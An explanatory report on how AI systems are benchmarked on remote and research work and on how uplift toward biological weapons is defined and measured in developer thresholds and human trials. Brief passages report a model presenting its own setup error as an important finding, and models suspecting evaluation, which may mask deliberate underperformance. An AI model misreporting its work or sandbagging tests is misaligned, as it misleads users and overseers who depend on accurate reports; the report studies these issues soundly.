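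The Center for AI Safety also switched to the scaffolds developers use every day, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. It paired each agent with a critic, a second AI agent that opens the finished files, checks them against the brief and sends them back for revision until it approves them or the money runs out. The critic helps because agents tend to overrate their own work.

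The announcement gives no scores for the launch models with this new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better elicitation. The three models in the 2026 test are easier to compare with each other because they all had a critic, the same time limit and the same software. Fable 5's larger budget may have contributed to its lead, but the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most projects would finish within them, which suggests that the extra $100 mostly covered Fable 5's higher price.

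### Why people still do the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated it on work by four earlier models, adjusting the cut-off until it passed about 3% of that work, close to the 3.3% that human judges passed.

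The automated judge passed far too many projects when the researchers applied it to two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.25% and 8.3%, respectively. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress between human evaluations, but it did not reliably measure how much work a client would accept.

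The brief for one project asked GPT-5.5 for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture should have been based on was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice this. Current AI agents are bad at operating such software, so an automated judge has the same weakness as the agents whose work it checks.

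The calibration probably made matters worse. The early models often failed in obvious ways, producing corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A cut-off that catches such failures may miss flaws in a newer model's work, which can look professional until somebody examines it closely. Human judges face the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Their evaluations took an average of 11.4 minutes at launch, and Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less as AI work became more complex, unless they had more experience or more time.

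### Longer projects were not harder for AI

On the RLI, the newer models' success rate, as judged by humans, stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, even though AI models usually do worse on coding tasks that take people longer.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the variety of the work. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a game can be quick for a skilled person but is beyond current models, while digital art and coding can take a person hours and a model minutes. Across this range, the type of project matters more than its length. Length may still matter within one type. A long animation could be harder for AI than a short one, even if a large data dashboard is easier than either.

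### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's benchmark, GDPval, gives a much more favourable picture of AI. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that people in their field might do at work, such as making a spreadsheet or slide deck from reference files. In one task, the model plays a firearms training coordinator who has to write a report for a police chief about buying new rifles. Experts compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

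Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors tested. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Experts usually preferred GPT-5's software work to a person's, but the model completed only 1.7% of RLI projects when Mazeika and colleagues tested it a few weeks later.

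Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a criticism from SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, that GDPval gives the model everything it needs to know, while finding the relevant information is a large part of most real jobs. That is a good reason to doubt that parity on GDPval means parity at work, but it doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI, because the RLI's researchers also made sure that the brief and input files contained everything necessary.

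RLI projects are also longer than GDPval tasks, taking a person more than twice as long on average. But length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap in scores, because models don't do much better on the RLI's short projects than on its long ones.

The type of work is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks call for writing, research or analysis, which language models are good at. Most RLI projects call for something people look at, listen to or play with, and the agent has to check that it looks or sounds right. The few successes at launch fit this pattern, and included reports, data collection, code for interactive charts, logos and simple audio editing. Agents often failed at architecture and game development because they could not inspect and correct their own work.

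The two benchmarks also judge work differently. GDPval's experts don't know which work is the AI's and only pick the better of two documents. They agree 71% of the time, according to SemiAnalysis. The RLI's judges know which work is the AI's and decide whether a client would accept it. These differences probably make the RLI stricter, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between near parity on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI.

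OpenAI has since moved to harder tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra.

SemiAnalysis released its own benchmark, GDPx, in November 2026. Its 206 tasks come from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. In one task, the model has to find the important facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. When GDPx launched, the best model completed only 12% of the work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmarks should not choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because the most advanced models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. That makes sense for anyone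 who wants to know where those models are worth paying for. But GDPx leaves out whole industries, such as government and real estate, so its scores don't measure the share of remote work that AI can do.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Researchers at Epoch AI have tested whether AI could replace them. In February 2026, Anson Ho tried AI on three of his own tasks, counting a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice. AI failed all three. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 had to analyse data and write an article about the results. Epoch AI reported that the article looked acceptable on the surface but had so many stylistic and factual problems that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

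In October, Epoch ran another, larger test, giving six models 11 tasks based on its regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to use tools and find background information for themselves, as Epoch's staff do. Epoch scored the results with a rubric listing what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

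*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but when it had to design one in the same style, it included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

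GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A busy reader might well have believed it. Only someone who understood the experiment well enough to suspect the set-up could correct the error, and that person could probably have run the experiment too.

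In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including these newer versions. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Eleven tasks at one research institute are a very small sample, and Epoch's staff decided for themselves what counts as acceptable. The test is still useful because the staff are judging work meant for their own use, so unlike the RLI's judges, who have to imagine a client, they know exactly what the work is for and what they would do with a flawed result.

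Epoch dropped one task from the October test because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The RLI similarly left out content writing. Leaving out such tasks makes a benchmark better at distinguishing strong models, but its score then understates how much of the original work AI can do.

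### Partial credit and finished work

Epoch's 65% measures something different from a similar figure in an MIT study. In Epoch's test, models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every result. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes the MIT study, which rated AI's work on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that somebody could use it without edits. In late 2025, models reached that level on roughly 65% of tasks.

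An average partial-credit score of 65% could mean that a model did 65% of tasks perfectly and produced nothing on the rest, or that it got 65% of the way on every task. An employer could hand over nearly two-thirds of the work in the first case and none of it in the second. Partial credit may also come mostly from the easy requirements, so the missing 35% may represent much more than a third of the difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

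A model that meets most of the requirements in each task may still finish few tasks, just as an AI that can do most tasks may be unable to do most jobs. If each task had ten independent requirements and the model had a 65% chance of meeting each one, it would finish only 1.3% of tasks (0.65¹⁰). Real requirements aren't independent, but results from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, show a similar effect. Its 91 tasks imitate projects lasting several weeks, with the necessary facts scattered among thousands of messages and files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

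All-or-nothing scores can be too strict as well. If a report meets 19 of 20 requirements and the last is a mislabelled chart, a person can correct it in a minute. In other cases, one mistake ruins the work. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. The right standard depends on how easily a person can find and fix the mistake. Rubrics rarely measure this, and neither does the RLI, which gives a nearly perfect animation the same failing score as an empty file. The RLI therefore also reports Elo scores, which are based on direct comparisons of two AI systems' work and can show progress on projects that both systems fail.

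A low rate of finished work can still save money if failures are cheap. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. On average this pays if

p × H > A + C

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, H is the freelancer's price, A is the cost of the AI's attempt and C is the cost of checking it. With Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% and the RLI's median price of $200, the left side is about $32, which has to cover both the attempt and the check. An attempt that used the whole $150 budget would save money only on projects priced above about $950, even if checking were free. Most attempts probably cost less than $150. Clients who know which projects suit AI can do much better than average, because p is far higher for a simple data dashboard than for a 3D animation.

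The formula also assumes that the client notices every failure, but poor work often reaches someone else first. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of 1,150 US workers, 40% of whom had, in the previous month, received low-quality AI work that they or a colleague then had to redo.

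## What counts as bioweapon uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Measuring it for biological weapons means comparing people who have an AI model with similar people who don't, whereas tests of remote work compare an AI system's output with a professional's. A model that explains a difficult technique perfectly gives no uplift to someone who already knows the technique or would have learned it just as easily elsewhere.

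### Absolute and ratio uplift

If p₀ is a person's chance of success without AI and p₁ is the chance with it, there are two simple ways to express uplift:

Absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

Ratio uplift = p₁ / p₀

Relative and absolute measures of uplift can rank the same risks in opposite orders. In a hypothetical case, AI raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1% to 5% and a trained scientist's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance rises fivefold and the scientist's only 1.5-fold, but the scientist gains 20 percentage points and the novice only 4. If 1,000 people in each group tried, AI would add 40 successes among the novices and 200 among the scientists.

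Absolute uplift is therefore more useful to a government, which also needs to know how many people would try. AI would add more successes among the novices than among the scientists if more than five times as many novices tried. AI might also lead more people to try. If 1,000 novices would try without AI and 2,000 with it, successes would rise from 10 to 100, so AI would add 90 rather than the 40 it would add if only 1,000 tried in both cases.

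The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is undefined if nobody succeeds without AI, and it can't exceed 2.5 for a person who starts at 40%. But it can give an earlier warning than the difference in percentage points. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is only 0.09 percentage points, but it is a tenfold increase, and two more tenfold increases would bring the chance to 10%.

Small gains can also multiply when a project has several difficult steps. If a person has a 50% chance at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. Raising the chance at each step to 70%, a 1.4-fold increase, raises the overall chance more than fivefold, to about 17%. But if the person has no chance at one of the steps, help with the other four leaves the overall chance at zero.

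### What different users already have

How much help a person needs depends on what they can do already.

| User | Already has | What AI would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with no scientific training | Time, some money and public information | Nearly all the knowledge, and enough coaching to make up for a lack of laboratory experience |
| Person with basic training, such as a science degree | General scientific knowledge and perhaps some laboratory classes | Specialist knowledge and help when something goes wrong |
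| Trained scientist outside the specialty | Laboratory skills, equipment and the ability to judge research papers | The specialty's know-how, including what experts rarely write down |
| Specialist team | Relevant knowledge, experience and equipment | Expertise that very few people have, or greater speed |
| State programme | Staff, money, facilities and protection from the police | The abilities of the world's best experts |

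A PhD student with access to a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material, is usually a trained scientist outside the specialty, but this depends on the student's field. A virology student may be close to a specialist, while a computer science student with the same access has basic training at best.

The student has a laboratory, which no chatbot can supply, and some tacit knowledge (unspoken skill learned through practice). AI might therefore give this student more absolute uplift than it gives a novice, who may fail even with excellent advice, or a specialist team, which may succeed without it.

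Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. This is only weak evidence about uplift, because a disgruntled virologist is more likely than an amateur to succeed with or without AI. Trained scientists are a smaller group than people with science degrees, although the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer.

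### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky proposed two tripwires for biological and chemical weapons. The basic one is an AI that can advise people as effectively as a human expert could. With its help, a college-educated person with a moderate amount of time and money but no deep relevant expertise would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The weapon need not be new, because the danger is that many more people could make one.

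A model crosses Karnofsky's advanced tripwire if it could bring several moderately resourced state programmes up to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could reach in 2023. Recruiting such experts for a secret project is difficult and risky, so AI could make secret programmes practical for more countries. Such a model would also need stronger protections, because a state could put far more effort than an individual into stealing it or getting around its safeguards.

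### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees, to create or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-1 covers "non-novel" weapons, meaning ones that people already know how to make.

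CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" and carry out the whole project, from design to deployment. Anthropic adds that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes.

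Anthropic adopted this version of CB-2 in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an independent database of company documents. Anthropic calls the change a clarification because, it says, its earlier arguments that models fell short of the old threshold would also show that they fall short of the new one.

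That reasoning is equally consistent with the new threshold being harder to cross. A model that saved an expert team a year of work could have counted as assistance under the old wording, but under the new wording it would also have to replace the specialist. The practical difference may be small, since *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, still describes Anthropic as assessing whether models can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them.

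Biological and chemical capabilities are one of three areas that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of a novice, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and criticises the High level as unclear.

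A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also reaches that level if, when connected to suitable equipment, it could make a regulated or novel threat from start to finish without human intervention, although this is not uplift because the model isn't helping a user.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

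Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Karnofsky quotes the 2024 wording of one, "Bio amateur enablement level 1", though Google's current policy may differ. A model reached this level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, increasing their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means".

| Threshold | User | Weapon | Comparison |
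|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Novel | A world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Novel, or also regulated if the AI works alone | None stated |
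| Google DeepMind, 2024 wording | Non-expert | Known | Other means |
| Karnofsky, basic | College-educated person without deep expertise | Known | Advice from a human expert |
| Karnofsky, advanced | Moderately resourced state programmes | State of the art or beyond | A well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 |

None of these thresholds sets a minimum uplift, either as an absolute gain or as a ratio. "Significantly" and "meaningful" could mean a gain of 4 points or 20. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the decision depends heavily on judgement.

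### Choosing the comparison

Several of the comparisons use a past year as their baseline. Without a fixed baseline, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that nobody reports. For example, five successive models might each add 3 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, taking it from 1% to 16%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added only 3 points to what was already available. Measured against the original 1%, the fifth model would show an uplift of 15 points.

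A fixed baseline gets harder to recreate over time. Search engines now show AI-generated answers, so researchers who want to limit a control group to the tools of 2021 must block those answers. Defining the baseline as "other means" avoids this problem, but the phrase could include rival AI models. A new model that gives the same help as a freely available one would then count as providing no uplift, even if both are dangerous.

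Anthropic partly deals with this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. For CB-1, the policy doesn't specify a baseline for "significantly help". Karnofsky quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that was clearer, comparing the risk with what people could do using resources such as search engines and textbooks.

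### Which thresholds cover the PhD student

A model that crosses CB-1 can significantly help someone with an undergraduate degree. A PhD student with the same model would probably succeed at least as often as that person, so CB-1 covers the student indirectly. But a model might be able to guide someone with laboratory skills and equipment through making a known weapon, yet be of little use to someone with only a degree. On a strict reading, that model would not cross CB-1. It would not cross CB-2 either, because the weapon is not novel.

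OpenAI's High level is also ambiguous about the PhD student. "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" could mean people with only that background or everyone with at least that background, and the student counts as a novice only on the second reading. Google's "non-expert" and Karnofsky's "no deep relevant expertise" probably include a student from a distant field and exclude one who already works on dangerous pathogens. Students between these two cases could be included or excluded.

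The gap matters less for novel weapons. A model that could help a lone student develop one could almost certainly help a well-funded team that includes recent PhDs, so it would cross CB-2. It would probably also reach OpenAI's Critical level, since an expert could do at least as much with it as the student. The gap for known weapons also matters less once a developer treats its models as having crossed CB-1, as Anthropic now does with several.

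A model can cross CB-1 even if a PhD student using it would still probably fail to build a weapon, because help can be significant without making success likely. The novice whose chance of success rises from 1% to 5%, for example, is still very likely to fail. Karnofsky's basic tripwire is stricter in this respect because it requires a substantial chance of success.

### The Nth Country Experiment

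Testing what new PhDs can do without specialist knowledge has a precedent. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California wanted to know how easily another country could develop nuclear weapons. According to Karnofsky, it asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon with basic support but no classified information, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

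Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent for testing his advanced tripwire. In an AI version, people with some expertise would attempt a safe task that normally requires the best experts, to test whether they could do it with a model's help.

The analogy has limits. The physicists only had to design a weapon, while CB-1, CB-2 and Karnofsky's basic tripwire also involve making and using one. Nuclear weapons also need materials that are very hard to obtain, so a country with a good design is still far from having a bomb. Karnofsky thinks there are plausibly some chemical or biological weapons that don't have this barrier. If he is right, lack of expertise is a larger part of what protects people from those weapons than from nuclear ones.

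The experiment also had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift. It showed only p₀, what trained people could do with public information. The more often people succeed without help, the less an AI adviser can add. If new PhDs can already do a task 90% of the time, even a perfect adviser can raise their success rate by only 10 percentage points.

### How controls on materials change the risk

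The same AI help is less dangerous where materials are harder to get. Karnofsky notes that effective restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might be enough to contain the risk from an AI adviser. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify what the customer wants them for.

Such controls affect the two measures of uplift differently. Suppose AI would raise a person's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and controls stop 90% of otherwise successful attempts, with or without AI. The chances become 0.1% and 0.5%. The ratio is still five, but absolute uplift falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4, an improvement that the ratio alone would not show. If AI also doubled the person's chance of getting past the controls, from 10% to 20%, the chance of success with AI would be 1%, ten times the chance without it.

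No US law required DNA providers to screen orders as of early 2026, according to Transformer. A 2023 executive order from President Biden would have made federally funded researchers buy from providers that screen orders, but President Trump rescinded it. Trump's own executive order would have extended the requirement to other researchers, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. Two senators then introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

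Stricter controls could move an unchanged model back below Karnofsky's basic tripwire, because the tripwire depends on the user's chance of success. CB-2 depends more on whether the model can replace a specialist, which DNA screening does little to change. A threshold that takes controls into account is closer to the real danger. However, a developer using one relies on controls it does not run, and a determined user could look for a country where they are weak. Karnofsky thinks it may be prudent to prepare for dangerous capabilities "in the world as it is", since they could emerge suddenly.

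Better detection and treatment would also reduce the harm from a successful attack, even if uplift stayed the same. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that AI has to strengthen society's preparedness faster than it increases the risk, and describes a programme to help trusted developers build such defences. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

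Motive is harder to account for. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. If most people who could carry out an attack don't want to, even a large uplift might lead to few additional attempts. But a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

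## How biological uplift is measured

Researchers can't ethically test whether AI helps people build a real weapon, so they use safer substitutes. The cheapest are sets of difficult biology questions. Written planning trials are closer to the real task, and laboratory trials, in which people carry out harmless procedures, are closer still. In 2025, AI outscored most experts on the questions and more than doubled people's scores on written plans, but it made no clear difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work.

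### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness. It tests how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. SecureBio wrote the questions so that nobody could find the answers online, and many draw on tacit knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts, according to Transformer. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on its system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model).

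A virologist who would get most of the questions wrong can still repeat an experiment, look at the result and ask colleagues, so these scores don't show that AI is better than virologists at virology. The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, therefore describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a whole misuse project. According to the report, 172 of the full test's 279 questions require images. Beam answered only the other 107, on which experts scored 21.1%, so its result is not directly comparable with a score on the full test.

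Other question sets are further from laboratory work. Ho and Berg compare the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a model has to find an error that the designers inserted into a published procedure, although anyone who wanted to misuse the procedure could read the correct version. By mid-2025, models were close to the maximum score on most of these tests. Harder versions lower scores for a while. On *LABBench2* (2026), which requires open answers and often makes the model find information in files, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench.

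As with other easy tests, a low score on a biology benchmark is more informative than a high one, because a high score doesn't show that a person could use the answers. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk, as METR (2026) argues.

A low score is less reassuring if the model recognised the test and underperformed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

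Researchers can also measure uplift by having people answer sets of questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, the models often did better on their own than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

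### Written plans

Anthropic has run several trials in which participants have up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group has only basic internet resources, while the other group can also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through two contracting firms. Deloitte, a professional services firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, listed no human uplift trial for any of the six other developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

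*Claude 4*, a set of online notes on the system card, reports that the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. Because the groups were so small, the ratio could easily have been very different. Within those margins, it could be as low as about 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as about 6.3 (76% against 12%).

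It would be reassuring if people using AI still wrote hopeless plans, because someone who can't plan a project is unlikely to complete it. Good plans show that AI helps with research and organisation, but not that the planner could do the practical work. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) notes that a real attempt would also take hands-on knowledge, materials and persistence.

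A plan can score most of the available points and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. Anthropic also had experts probe Opus 4 directly, and they noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process. But the model made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", according to the system card, as quoted by The Stack.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in a virology planning trial with PhD-level biologists. Average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model, according to *Section 2*. Graders also found an average of 4.3 critical failures in plans made with Mythos Preview, clearly fewer than the 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6 but still enough to make a plan fail.

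Trained people may gain more from AI than beginners do. In a trial OpenAI published in 2024, which included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

### A threshold no model could reach

Before the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic had decided that a fivefold uplift would mean "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg pointed out that the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, perfect plans from everyone who used the model would have produced only a fourfold uplift, so no model could have reached the threshold.

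If scores can't exceed 100%, a fivefold threshold is reachable only when the control group scores 20% or less. Ho and Berg acknowledge that Anthropic's scale might go above 100%, and the system card didn't give its range.

In practice, a lower threshold mattered more. According to *Claude 4*, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable, which meant a score of 70% with this control group. An uplift of 2.53 still concerned Anthropic because it was "sufficiently close" to 2.8.

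One remedy is to set a harder task so that the control group scores lower. Another is to use absolute uplift, which was 38 percentage points here. A third is to compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which have no upper limit. If the scores were chances of success, the odds would be 25 to 75 (0.33) for the control group and 63 to 37 (1.70) for the group with Opus 4. The odds would therefore have risen 5.1-fold, passing a fivefold threshold, although a fivefold rise in scores was impossible. A rubric score is not really a chance of success, so this doesn't mean that Opus 4 was over Anthropic's line. But a developer that announces a multiple in advance should also say which measure it applies to and check that the threshold can be reached.

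### What outsiders can check

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, complained more broadly that companies published so little about their biological evaluations, apart from the public question sets, that outsiders mostly had to take the results on trust. Anthropic didn't publish the rubric for its planning trial or explain where its uplift thresholds came from. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric could itself help someone plan an attack, but publishing the range of a scoring scale would pose little risk. Companies also have an incentive to test lightly, because a worrying result means more work and possibly a delayed release.

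The number of published evaluations also varied by company. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any. Since each company mostly ran private tests on its own models, outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Government institutes and research organisations such as RAND do compare models from several companies, but less often, and they may not get access before release.

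Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections for Opus 4, because the same evaluations made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. They wanted harder tests, including ones in a real laboratory, to reduce the uncertainty.

### The Active Site trial

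Laboratory trials were rare before mid-2025. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024 with basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance, according to Último Segundo. Other published studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial.

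The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The control group's computers blocked AI tools, including the AI answers in search engines.

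Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together used a harmless substitute to model how a laboratory produces a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given no instructions beyond the goal of each task, had to choose their own materials from a long inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

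The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. But the smallest P value in the table is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one of several comparisons and was calculated without the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

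Other results also showed signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people succeeded with AI than without it. After the trial, they combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gives a more sensitive estimate of the average effect. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

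If AI had raised completion sharply, that would have been much better evidence of uplift than any test score, but it wouldn't have shown that the participants could build a weapon. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

### What the trial could not detect

When so few people finish, even a large effect is hard to detect, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI had no effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished with AI and five without, and a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

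The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about 320 people (n), more than four times as many as in the trial. If AI made people 1.42 times as likely to finish the core tasks, which is the pooled estimate for a single task, each group would need about 1,500 people.

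Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had also expected more people to finish. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of that size, but it turned out to have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's rate, so the true effect of AI could be a three-quarters cut in completion or a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

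The upper end of that range matters most for a tripwire. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it doesn't show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

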